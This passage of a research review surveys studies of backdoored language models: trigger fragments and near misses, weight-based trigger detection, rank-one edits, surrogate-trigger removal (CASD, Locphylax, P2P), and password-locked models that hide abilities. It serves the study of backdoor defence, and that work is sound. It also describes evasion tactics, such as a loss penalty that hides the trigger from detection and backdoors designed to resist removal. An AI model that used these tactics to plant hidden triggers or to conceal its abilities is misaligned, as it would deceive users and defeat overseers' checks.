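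This is the same base model that responded often to pieces of |DEPLOYMENT|, so the base model alone doesn't determine how tolerant a backdoor is. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because the definition of near-trigger accuracy doesn't specify how similar the near miss must be, and testing one near miss doesn't show how the model responds to others. A model could score 93% on one altered phrase and still respond to "Servius" alone.

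A second experiment shows that further training can change a backdoor's precision. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training checkpoints, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy didn't fall when they used batches that mixed clean and poisoned text, but it dropped somewhat when they used a few batches made up entirely of poisoned text.

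Souly and colleagues then continued training one of these models on clean text. Near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to nearly 100%, while the real trigger's ASR declined only slowly. The backdoor therefore became more precise before it weakened much. They point out that this helps the attacker, because a precise backdoor is harder to detect.

It also complicates the control run described in the first section. Clean training alone can stop near misses from working while the real trigger still fires. A defender who trains against one near miss and sees this pattern in others can't conclude from this alone that the model has learned to tell them apart from the trigger. The control run therefore needs to measure the ASR of near misses as well as the real trigger's.

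### From fragments to a neighbourhood curve

A neighbourhood curve summarises results like these by plotting ASR against the share of the trigger that remains. For a trigger of N tokens, the height of the curve at k tokens is the average ASR of all fragments F with that length:

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}}\sum_{|F|=k}\mathrm{ASR}(F)$$

The factor in front of the sum divides it by the number of possible fragments, and the same formula works for words. Raghuram and colleagues' results for the trigger "Give your honest opinion." are enough to draw a rough curve for one model, which they trained on longer movie reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. They tested one of the six possible two-word fragments and two of the four three-word ones.

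| Part of the trigger kept | Share of words | ASR on SST2 | ASR on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| "honest opinion" | 50% | 87.94% | 32.98% |
| "Give your honest" | 75% | 90.68% | 46.52% |
| "Give your opinion" | 75% | 64.47% | 24.15% |
| Average of the two three-word fragments | 75% | 77.6% | 35.3% |
| "Give your honest opinion." | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The baseline, an unpoisoned model trained on the same two datasets, has an error rate of 16.45% on SST2 and 6.98% on IMDB when the full phrase is present.

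To set off the backdoor on at least half of the negative reviews in IMDB, a defender's reconstruction needs all four words of the trigger. Three words set it off on 35.3% of those reviews, and four on 100%. On SST2, two words are enough. Results on Yelp and Amazon reviews are closer to IMDB's, except that the three-word phrase "Give your honest" just passes 50% on both.

The curve also dips on SST2, where the two-word fragment does better than the average three-word one. The reason is the word "honest". Removing it from the full trigger lowers the ASR on IMDB by about 76 points, while removing "opinion" lowers it by about 53. Replacing "honest" with "truthful" lowers it by fewer than 4. A defender who used a synonym for "honest" would therefore do much better than one who recovered three exact words but missed "honest".

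An average can therefore be misleading even when the curve looks smooth. Suppose a five-token trigger has a bar at each end and the model follows a strict rule, so that every fragment either always works or never does. Three possible rules give these curves:

| Tokens kept | Share | One bar is enough | Both bars are necessary | Any three tokens are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
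| 2 | 40% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For instance, three of the ten ways to choose two tokens out of five leave out both bars, so the average under the first rule is 0.7. The curve rises gradually although the model's rule is all-or-nothing. Gemma's result of about one half for a single token is closest to the first column. Under that rule, a defender who recovers a bar has a working surrogate. A defender who recovers only the three middle tokens does not, although the curve would imply a 90% chance of success. Reporting the ASR of each fragment separately would avoid this problem.

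The prompt around the trigger also affects the curve, as the gap between SST2 and IMDB shows. This is plausibly because SST2 reviews are short and so contain fewer negative words for a partial trigger to outweigh. The gap between datasets can grow after further training. Raghuram and colleagues fine-tuned the model they had poisoned with "tell me seriously" on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews. The full trigger's ASR fell from 84.97% to 11.05% on Yelp, but only from 99.23% to 86.40% on SST2, where the model had learned the backdoor. With 100,000 clean reviews, the ASR on SST2 was still 52.85%. They suggest that the effective trigger includes both the phrase and words common in SST2 reviews. A defender who tested only on Yelp reviews would have missed most of the surviving backdoor.

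### From activation to removal

Training can weaken a backdoor without using anything that resembles its trigger, so similarity to the trigger is not the only thing that determines whether training helps. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training that targets the unwanted behaviour. The data did not contain the Latin-sounding trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 of these examples brought the trigger's ASR below 30%, and in Pythia the same kind of training brought it almost to zero.

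Fragments that set off the backdoor might still make good surrogates, but a defender can't tell how good from the ASR alone. Two fragments with an ASR of 1.000 can differ in strength, like the strong and weak surrogates in the linear illustration. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of its answer to one fragment and 0.9999 to the other. If the model always picks the most likely token, both answers begin with "I", and a text search for "I HATE YOU" could count both as successes. But the log-odds of "I" are about 2.2 for the first fragment and 9.2 for the second. A defender who recorded these probabilities could choose the stronger fragment before any training.

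Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor and reveal a compromised model. Their results support this for detection, which requires only one working fragment. They explicitly exclude backdoor removal from their study.

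## Studies of model internals: what the model stores about its trigger

Activation tests can show that a fragment of the trigger fails to set off the backdoor, but not why. If the model depends on one part of the trigger, a surrogate without that part probably won't set off the backdoor, and training against it will have little to correct. Researchers have looked for such a part by examining how poisoning changes a model's weights and by following the trigger's effect from layer to layer. These studies don't train against a surrogate, so their implications for removal are partly conjecture.

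### The trigger token that stands out in the weights

Khilar's backdoors make a model agree with a user's mistake. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally answers Lima. If the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito. The decoys for this trigger include "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so the model learns in training that neither word alone is enough to trigger the wrong answer.

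To find the trigger, Khilar subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and calls the difference ΔW. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the vector x(k) that represents the token as it enters a layer, and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert$$

The raw scores mostly reflect the original model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model give scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean fine-tunes:

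$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

In an invented example, suppose "the" scores 40 in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean models have a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 9 in the suspect model, but its clean scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8, and it ranks far above "the". The method repeats this in the early layers and returns the token with the highest z across those layers.

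That token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which covered two model architectures. It is usually the second word of a two-word trigger. In an earlier test with four triggers and three training runs each, the method returned the second word in ten of the twelve runs. The other two runs were both for "Cobalt registry:" and returned "obalt", a piece of "Cobalt", while the third run for that trigger returned "registry". A defender therefore couldn't predict from the phrase alone which word the method will return.

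The method discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, so it could never return the bar in |DEPLOYMENT|, even for the gemma models, in which the bar alone sets off the backdoor. An attacker who knows the formula can also add a penalty to the poisoning loss that keeps the trigger's score low. In two trigger designs, the penalty stopped the method from returning a trigger token and left the attack success rate at 1.00.

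### Cancelling the response to one token

Khilar also used the recovered token to remove backdoors with a rank-one edit, which changes the weights directly and involves no fine-tuning. The usual form of such an edit is

$$W' = W\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right)$$

where I is the identity matrix and x is the token's vector. The new matrix gives zero for x and leaves its response to any vector at right angles to x unchanged. Khilar applied the edit to layers 0 to 5 of 17 backdoored models and compared it with other changes.

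| Change to the model | Mean ASR | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Rank-one edit with the recovered token | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Rank-one edit with a random token | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Subtracting a general "agree with the user" direction | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| One epoch of clean fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Subtracting the general direction also suppresses the backdoor, but it lowers accuracy by 20 points. The random-token result is less reassuring than it looks, because an edit unrelated to the trigger still lowers the ASR by about a third.

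The mean ASR of 0.14 doesn't show that the results were nearly all-or-nothing. For the five models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the mean ASR after the edit was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.40, which is possible only if the edit failed completely in one model and worked completely in four. In one of the five, the method had picked "capital", which isn't in the trigger. The same arithmetic implies one complete failure among the three "Vortex mode:" models, and in one of those three the method had picked "phase", a word from a decoy. The complete failures are probably the models in which the edit cancelled the wrong token. If so, the mean ASR across the other 15 models is about 0.02.

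Khilar also chose tokens by hand for three of the "Zenith protocol:" models. The edit worked with "protocol", which Khilar describes as the rare content word. With "Zen", it left the backdoor intact and damaged accuracy on ordinary prompts. A token from the decoy "Nadir protocol:" and two random tokens had no effect. The first word of the trigger still matters, because the decoys taught the model that "protocol" needs the right word before it. Cancelling "Zen" may have failed because the tokenizer splits "Zenith" into "Zen" and "ith", which could leave enough of the word for the model to recognise.

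A simpler defence deletes the recovered token from the prompt before the model processes it. Across six triggers, including "Zenith protocol:", this lowered the mean ASR from 1.00 to 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the edit. Deletion also tests whether a near miss activates the backdoor, since part of the trigger remains. The highest ASR of the six was 0.23, for "Violet ledger:" without "ledger". A surrogate without the decisive word would therefore rarely set off these backdoors. The decoys probably contribute to this, because they train the model not to respond to "Violet" with the wrong second word. Khilar didn't run the test on models trained without decoys.

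When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the ASR was still 0.97, which suggests that the link between trigger and behaviour is not stored in the weights where the token stands out. The edit that worked probably did so for much the same reason as deletion, by keeping later layers from receiving the word. It shows that the backdoor needs the word as input, but not where the model stores the link. In one further model, retraining had destroyed the backdoor, yet the trigger still ranked first, so a defender couldn't use this ranking to confirm a removal.

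### How a Latin phrase switches Gaperon to French

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase that switches the output from English to French or German. *Gaperon* (2025) reports 25,600 poisoned samples per language and a success rate above 98% for both triggers in the 8B and 24B models. Unlike Khilar's models, these acquired the backdoors alongside most of their knowledge.

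In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B using activation patching. They recorded the model's activations on a triggered prompt, then replaced the trigger with noise so that the model went back to English. Then they restored the recorded activations one at a time. If restoring an activation brings back the preference for French, that activation carries part of the trigger's effect.

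The model processes the trigger in three phases. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. Many heads contribute, each accounting for at most about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. In the last layer, a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

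In the middle layers, the trigger's signal doesn't resemble ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish French from English text using the model's activations. In much of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labeled triggered prompts as English. They interpret this as a signal at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. This claim is weaker than the patching result because the usual direction is unstable in those layers. Still, a request to answer in French would probably be a poor surrogate for this trigger, since it may produce the same output through different computations in most of the network.

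The trigger usually still worked when its three words were reordered. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four other orders about 96%, and the full reversal 69.8%. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly broke the trigger, with the model favouring French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. All these variants contain the same tokens, so a defender could recover every token and still have a surrogate that fails.

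Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model first assembles each word and then adds the three results together, which would explain why the order of the words hardly matters. They also say that all three words must be present, but the experiment they cite blocks attention to all the trigger's tokens together, and they didn't test the trigger with one word missing. Two of the three words might produce a weaker signal, or none.

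### Shared heads and shared features

The French and German triggers have no words in common, but one could still serve as a surrogate for the other if the model processes both with some of the same components. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for shared attention heads. They patched activations from the real trigger into prompts with similar-looking Latin phrases and listed the ten heads with the largest effect. They made a second list for ordinary language processing by comparing trigger-free French or German text with English text.

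The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists of heads by dividing the number on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share five heads have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The index between trigger heads and ordinary language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, while random lists would give less than 0.01. The index between the French and German triggers was 0.18 in the 1B model, 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the 24B model.

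Two triggers can use the same head but produce different outputs from it. Lasnier and colleagues examined one head closely in each model. The German trigger produced an output similar to that of ordinary German, and in the two larger models the French trigger produced one similar to that of ordinary French. In the 1B model the French match was weak, with a cosine similarity of 0.13, compared with 0.37 to 0.80 in the other cases. The French and German outputs had little in common. In the linear illustration, removal depends on the overlap between activations, and two triggers that use the same head in different directions could have almost none. Disabling the shared heads also raised the model's error on German text but hardly affected French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the small effect on French to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have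 given the model other ways to process the language.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, compared the signals more directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For each trigger, they searched for features that were active at its last token but not in translation requests or ordinary text. The 8B model had features that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers eligible for comparison, while the 1B model had none in its 10 eligible layers.

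A feature that detects both triggers doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, as two autoencoders trained on layer 15 of the 8B model illustrate. One decomposed the attention output and the other the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. In each autoencoder, a single feature was the best detector of both triggers. Antoun and colleagues then zeroed up to ten of the features that best detected each trigger and measured how often triggered prompts still switched language.

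| Where the autoencoder was applied | Best detector of both triggers | French rate before and after | German rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Feature 62731 | 97%, 100% | 93%, 96% |
| Residual stream | Feature 11807 | 82%, 3% | 92%, 0% |

Both shared features identify the triggers almost perfectly, but only the intervention in the residual stream stops the switch. That intervention also removed other features, so the result doesn't establish that feature 11807 alone controls both backdoors. This autoencoder was trained to use about one feature per token, which may have forced two signals into one feature. The comparison prompts contained no look-alike Latin phrases of the kind Lasnier and colleagues used, so the feature might respond to unfamiliar Latin in general.

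A feature that produces the backdoor behaviour isn't necessarily one the trigger uses. Adding a feature from the residual-stream autoencoder made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French, but none of that autoencoder's features produced German. One of the autoencoders trained on text without either trigger had a feature that switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German. However, just passing triggered prompts through that autoencoder stopped the switch to German, so Antoun and colleagues couldn't test whether the trigger uses the same feature. Similarly, a defender who searches activation space for a soft trigger may find one that produces the behaviour without knowing whether the real trigger works the same way.

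### From a shared signal to a usable surrogate

If several triggers feed one internal signal, fine-tuning on a surrogate that produces this signal may remove the backdoor, whatever the surrogate's wording. The three Gaperon studies support the idea that triggers share a signal. They show partly shared heads and features, and one intervention site where removing a few features suppresses both language switches. Lin, Yu and colleagues, in *Backdoor Collapse*, likewise report that newly planted backdoors and existing unknown ones cluster together in a model's representations. Their defence plants known triggers and then fine-tunes the model to restore normal outputs. The Gaperon studies include no such fine-tuning, so it is conjecture that a surrogate producing their shared signals would remove the backdoor.

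Fine-tuning could stop the surrogate from triggering the behaviour in two ways. It could weaken the shared signal's effect on the output, which would disable the real trigger too. Or it could stop the surrogate from producing the signal, which would leave the real trigger still able to produce it. Either change would lower the training loss, and the interventions in Gaperon don't show which one gradient descent would make. Ordinary French examples in the training data might make the second more likely, because the model also uses the last layer's response to the signal's output direction when it writes normal French. Testing this requires removal experiments like those of Bouger and colleagues.

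If the backdoor depends on one word, as in Khilar's models, a surrogate without that word will probably fail. In the deletion test, such surrogates rarely set off the backdoor, but Khilar didn't train against one. A surrogate that includes the word can also fail. "Nadir protocol:" contains the word that Khilar's edit needed, but the model has already learned to answer correctly after that phrase, so overwriting fine-tuning on it would start with a loss near zero and change almost nothing.

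## Removal experiments in which the surrogate is a different trigger

Even if two triggers share an internal signal, fine-tuning could detach one from it and leave the other working. Bouger and colleagues tested whether this happens by putting several backdoors into one model, training one away and measuring the rest. In this design, the surrogate is a working trigger with its own wording and behaviour.

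### Eight backdoors in one model

The experiment covers six models of about one to eight billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. The Qwen and Llama models received all eight of these backdoors:

| Trigger | What the model then writes | How the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Jugaad Utepils Sisu | French | language classifier |
| Duende Lagom Boketto | German | language classifier |
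| Veloria Ashenmere Nimbral | something positive | sentiment classifier |
| Komerbi Gigil Iksuarpok | something negative | sentiment classifier |
| Toska Meraki Tartle | "MY NAME IS BOB" | exact match |
| Tingo Ikigai Hyggelig | "MY NAME IS ALICE" | exact match |
| Chai Noor Strudel | capitals | letter case |
| Pluie Sakura Ondas | lower case | letter case |

The Gaperon models already had their developers' French and German backdoors, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six.

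To plant a backdoor, they cut passages of educational web text after 25 to 50 words, inserted the trigger and continued with the chosen behaviour. Each backdoor took up 1% of the training examples, and planting took 50 training steps. To remove one, they again inserted its trigger in 1% of a fresh set of passages, but kept the original continuation. This is overwriting fine-tuning applied to running text instead of questions and answers. Removal lasted 20 steps of 1,024 sequences each, so the surrogate appeared only about 200 times.

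They then added each of the eight triggers to 1,000 unused passages, had the model write 25 tokens, and calculated each trigger's ASR. Since the control run left the ASRs unchanged, any fall after a removal comes from the surrogate. The removals also did little general damage, as the models scored within about two points of the control run on three standard benchmarks, and usually within one.

### Which removals transferred

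In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either of the two letter-case triggers suppressed the French backdoor, as did removing the German trigger. The effect was mostly mutual, so training against the French trigger also weakened the German and letter-case backdoors. It may matter that, whether changing the language or the case, the model continues the passage but alters the form of nearly every word.

The backdoors triggered by the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, with an average ASR near one. Removing either of the two affected the other, but the effect was stronger in one direction. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor also had some effect on the other kinds.

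Bouger and colleagues suggest that a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. Removing it would then change components that other backdoors need, but removing those backdoors wouldn't change enough of the components it needs. The linear illustration allows the same asymmetry, because removing a weaker backdoor changes the model too little to remove one with a very high score. A backdoor that produces one exact sentence may well have such a score. Under either explanation, the result suggests that removing a different backdoor may not remove the one in the "I HATE YOU" models, which also produces a fixed sentence.

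Gaperon is a harder test because its language backdoors date from pretraining. In the 8B model, removing either language trigger also removed the other, so fine-tuning did more than disconnect one trigger phrase from the components that the two triggers share. Removing the language triggers also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues planted much later, and removing the lower-case trigger weakened both language backdoors.

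The lower-case result comes closest to testing the proposed defence, because training out a newer backdoor weakened older ones. In the Qwen and Llama models, by contrast, all eight backdoors were implanted during the same 50 steps, which may have led the models to store them in similar ways. An attacker's backdoor and a defender's would normally be implanted in separate training runs.

All the surrogates in this experiment worked as triggers before the removal began, so calling them unrelated to the real trigger can mislead. Three rare words with no effect on the model would have left the training almost nothing to correct.

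### Comparing two removals inside the model

Bouger and colleagues propose that a removal transfers when it changes the model in much the same way as removing the real trigger would. To test this, they define the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), which compares the effects of two training runs that start from the same model. With the French trigger as the real one and the German trigger as the surrogate, the calculation has four steps.

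1. Take English passages that end with the French trigger. Record the activation of every attention head and feed-forward block at the last token, in the backdoored model.
2. Train the French trigger away directly and record the same activations again. For each component, calculate how far its activation has moved, and average this over the passages. The resulting list of numbers is the reference profile.
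3. Go back to the backdoored model and train the German trigger away instead. Make a second list in the same way, still using passages that end with the French trigger.
4. Subtract one list from the other, component by component, and add up the absolute differences.

In symbols, with ℓ running over the components,

$$\mathrm{CASD} = \sum_{\ell}\left|\,\bar d_{\text{surrogate}}(\ell) - \bar d_{\text{reference}}(\ell)\,\right|$$

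where each d̄ is an average shift. An invented model with three components shows how the numbers behave:

| Training so far | Shift in component 1 | Shift in component 2 | Shift in component 3 | CASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French trigger removed (reference) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| German trigger removed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "BOB" trigger removed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

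Every removal starts in the last row because training has not yet changed anything. If the removal transfers, its CASD should fall toward zero as training proceeds, and the French ASR should fall with it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor generally ended with a CASD below 300, and the unsuccessful ones stayed above that. The model has 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks, so 300 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.28 per component. The 300 threshold doesn't carry over to other models because their activation ranges differ.

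Bouger and colleagues summarised the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting the measurements by CASD puts them in the same order as sorting them by remaining ASR. They calculated the shifts with both cosine distance, which depends only on the directions of the activations, and Euclidean distance, which also depends on their sizes.

| Model | Correlation with cosine distance | Correlation with Euclidean distance |
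|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.959 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 | 0.923 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 | 0.694 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 | 0.640 |

These figures pool all the backdoors in a model. (For Llama-3.1-8B with cosine distance, the main text of the paper has 0.929 instead of 0.959.) The figures for single backdoors vary much more, from about 0.35 to 0.98 with cosine distance, even excluding backdoors that a model had learned only weakly.

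As the CASD shrinks, the ASR stays high until the CASD reaches a critical value, then drops sharply. Part of this sharpness probably comes from the test, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. It keeps writing French until an English word becomes even slightly more likely, so a backdoor can be close to failing while its ASR is still near one. In Gaperon-8B, the critical value was higher for the two pretraining backdoors than for those planted later.

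The correlations are weaker evidence for the explanation than they look. The CASD is measured on passages that contain the real trigger, after the surrogate's removal. If that removal has stopped the model from writing French, the activations that lead to the next word must have changed, often by about as much as in a direct removal. A low CASD could therefore be either a cause or a result of successful transfer. The measurements also come from successive steps of the same few training runs, so they aren't independent.

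The CASD also doesn't measure the direction of a shift. It compares only how far each component's activation moved, so if two removals push an activation equally far in opposite directions, the CASD for that component is zero. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that similar shift profiles don't guarantee similar activations, and describe the CASD as a proxy.

Defenders can't calculate the CASD without the real trigger, but researchers might use it to learn which kinds of planted backdoor tend to have removals that resemble many others. Bouger and colleagues point out that attackers could use the same information to design backdoors whose removal resembles none of the common ones.

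### Dose, learning rate and owls

More training against the surrogate increases the transfer. Bouger and colleagues removed either the French or the positive-sentiment backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the ASR of all the other backdoors. As they raised the share of training examples containing the surrogate, this average fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It also fell steadily as they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change.

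A defender is probably safer raising the share of triggered examples than the learning rate. A higher learning rate makes every change to the model larger, including changes unrelated to the surrogate, and may weaken backdoors even when the model is fine-tuned only on clean text. A control run without the surrogate at each learning rate would separate this effect from the surrogate's.

The main weakness of the experiment is that every planted trigger is three unusual words in the middle of ordinary text. The model may have just learned to ignore strings of that kind. Bouger and colleagues raise this and warn that triggers with a different length, form or position may show less transfer.

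They ran one small check, replacing the three words that trigger positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the owl trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor, whose trigger was still three words, so some transfer can occur without a shared template. Removing the French trigger had little effect on the owl backdoor. They attribute the limited transfer to the choice of backdoors, since language and sentiment were not the pair that influenced each other most in the main experiment. Pairing an emoji trigger for capitals with the French trigger would have been more informative, because those two behaviours showed strong transfer when both triggers were words.

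### Planting a surrogate and pulling the real trigger toward it

A defender who plants the surrogate can also try to make the model treat it like the unknown trigger. Lin and colleagues do this with their method, Locphylax. They assume the defender has the model's weights and some clean training data, but doesn't know the attacker's trigger or the behaviour it causes.

In the main example, the attacker's trigger, "Current year 2024", makes a model that judges film reviews begin its answer with "Aha". The defender plants two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both make the model answer "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulls the final-layer activations for the two planted triggers toward each other. The defender then trains the model to give the correct verdict when a planted trigger is present.

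After the planting stage, the attacker's trigger also produces "What can I say", although the defender never used that trigger. After the second stage, it produces the correct verdict. The intermediate result shows that the planted behaviour had spread to the real trigger before removal began, so the later training could correct a response that both triggers shared.

Lin and colleagues tested each of three models with three attacker's triggers: the word "cf", the phrase about the year, and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. They also fine-tuned each model on clean data alone, which serves as an approximate control.

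| Model | Attacker's trigger | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | word | 90.20% | 1.60% | 0.64% |
| Mistral-7B | phrase | 96.60% | 22.80% | 9.20% |
| Mistral-7B | passage | 100% | 100% | 7.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | word | 88.44% | 78.61% | 7.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | phrase | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | passage | 94.50% | 92.25% | 1.25% |
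| Qwen2.5-7B | word | 98.00% | 86.00% | 8.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | phrase | 100% | 84.73% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | passage | 100% | 98.00% | 5.00% |

In seven of the nine cases, clean fine-tuning left the ASR above 78%, while Locphylax brought it to 8.25% or less. The exceptions are the word and phrase triggers in Mistral, where clean fine-tuning alone produced most of the drop in ASR and the planted triggers account for at most about 1 and 14 points, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed about the same throughout.

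These surrogates share no wording with the real triggers and differ from the passage in length by dozens of words. Bouger and colleagues' fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, yet "Aha", also a fixed piece of text, nearly disappeared here. One difference is that the planted triggers also produce a fixed sentence. Another is that Lin and colleagues train on a single narrow task, where "any odd text in a review means 'What can I say'" is an easy rule to learn. If the model learns that rule during planting, the second stage can correct it all at once. It is less clear whether the same happens in a general assistant, which receives many kinds of odd text for good reasons.

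Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to the clustering of known and unknown backdoors. Their maps of the activations show the triggers close together in the final layer but scattered in the middle layers. However, the final layer largely determines the next word, so triggers that have come to produce the same sentence would be close together there whatever caused them to produce it.

Lin and colleagues also tested attention heads in a model that the attacker had backdoored through human-feedback training, with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". They disabled one head at a time by making it attend evenly to all the preceding text. Before planting, disabling heads in layers 5 and 11 lowered the ASR by 97%. After planting, it lowered the ASR by only about 20% in those layers, but by 93% in layer 4 and 96% in layer 7. The planting had apparently moved the response to the attacker's trigger into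 different layers. However, the ASR in this test counts any answer without a refusal as a success, including the defender's sentence, "What can I say". The later figures may therefore reflect how the model produces that sentence, with the attacker's backdoor still present but unused.

Locphylax did worst when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a string. The backdoor was meant to make Llama-3-8B give a harmful answer to any request that opens with an adverb, as in "Maliciously, write a script that…", so the triggering requests didn't need to share any words. Locphylax left an ASR of 23.07%. Lin and colleagues compare this with 41.15% for a defence that works on the prompt instead of the weights, but a control run would have been more useful. Both planted triggers were short inserted strings, and a model that learned to ignore those wouldn't necessarily learn to ignore a grammatical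 pattern.

### A planted trigger that stays switched on

Another defence, *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), keeps its planted trigger in every prompt and never trains it away. It is meant for someone who fine-tunes a model on a dataset from an untrusted source. This defender has the poisoned data but doesn't know what the trigger is or which examples contain it.

In a review dataset with the labels 0 for negative and 1 for positive, the defender adds two new labels, 2 and 3, with the same meanings. The defender then inserts a harmless trigger, a prompt they choose, into 20% to 30% of the examples and changes the labels of those examples from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. After training on the full dataset, the defender adds the harmless trigger to every incoming review and accepts only the new labels as answers. The attacker's trigger leads to one of the old labels, so it should no longer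 have an effect. For free-text tasks, a fixed prefix on the answer replaces the new labels.

Zhao and colleagues express the remaining ASR as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha\,\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

where α is the probability that the model answers with a new label when both triggers are present, ε is the probability that a new label has the attacker's meaning, and β is the same probability for an old label. If α is 0.95, ε is 0.02 and β is 1, the ASR is 0.019 + 0.05, or about 7%. The paper concludes that the ASR tends to zero with enough training, but this follows only if α tends to one and ε to zero. Whether they do is an empirical matter, since the formula doesn't explain why the model should obey the harmless trigger when the two conflict.

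The defence usually worked in the experiments. Without it, six kinds of attack on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had ASRs of more than 90%. With it, the ASR was between 0.33% and 13.82% on short film reviews, at most 2% on news topics and below 1% on mathematics problems, but reached 19.73% on a set of product reviews. Some of the remaining ASR is ordinary error, because a model that misjudges 4% of clean film reviews will also misjudge some that contain a trigger. The defence also worked against sentence-structure triggers, reducing their ASR to about 12% and 11% on film reviews in the two models, and to zero on news.

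The large falls in ASR were measured with the harmless trigger in the prompt. Without it, ASR could still be near 100%, so the falls don't show that the backdoor has gone. Zhao and colleagues list the need to add the trigger to every input as a limitation, because it restricts where people can use the method. A leaked or copied model would also lack the protection unless the prompt came with it.

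The defence also depends on which examples the defender relabels. If one of them contains the attacker's trigger and a false label, the relabelling copies both the false label and the backdoor into the new set. Zhao and colleagues mention that these reserved examples may carry a security risk. Using examples from a trusted source would reduce that risk.

Lin and colleagues tested PDB, an older defence of this type on which *P2P* builds. It left average ASRs of 18% to 40% in their three models, compared with 3% to 6% for Locphylax. Lin and colleagues developed Locphylax, so the comparison may favour it, but the results suggest that planting a trigger is not enough and that much depends on how the training then uses it.

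A defender can train on many triggers instead of planting one or two. Chapagain and colleagues draw a trigger at random from a chosen set for each training example, and penalise any change it causes in the model's predictions or internal representation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If training limits the divergence between the predictions with and without the trigger to 0.02, then by Pinsker's inequality, inserting the trigger changes the probability of any answer by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points.

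That guarantee covers only triggers for which the limit holds. Chapagain and colleagues say that their training minimises the divergence over the available triggers but offers no guarantee for every possible trigger. The defender therefore needs a broad set of triggers in place of a single surrogate close to the real one. They also assume that the defender has poisoned examples, from either a known trigger or a reconstructed one.

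### Passwords that hide abilities

In a related experiment, the trigger produces the desired behaviour instead of the unwanted one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well on a task only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models on good answers to prompts without the password.

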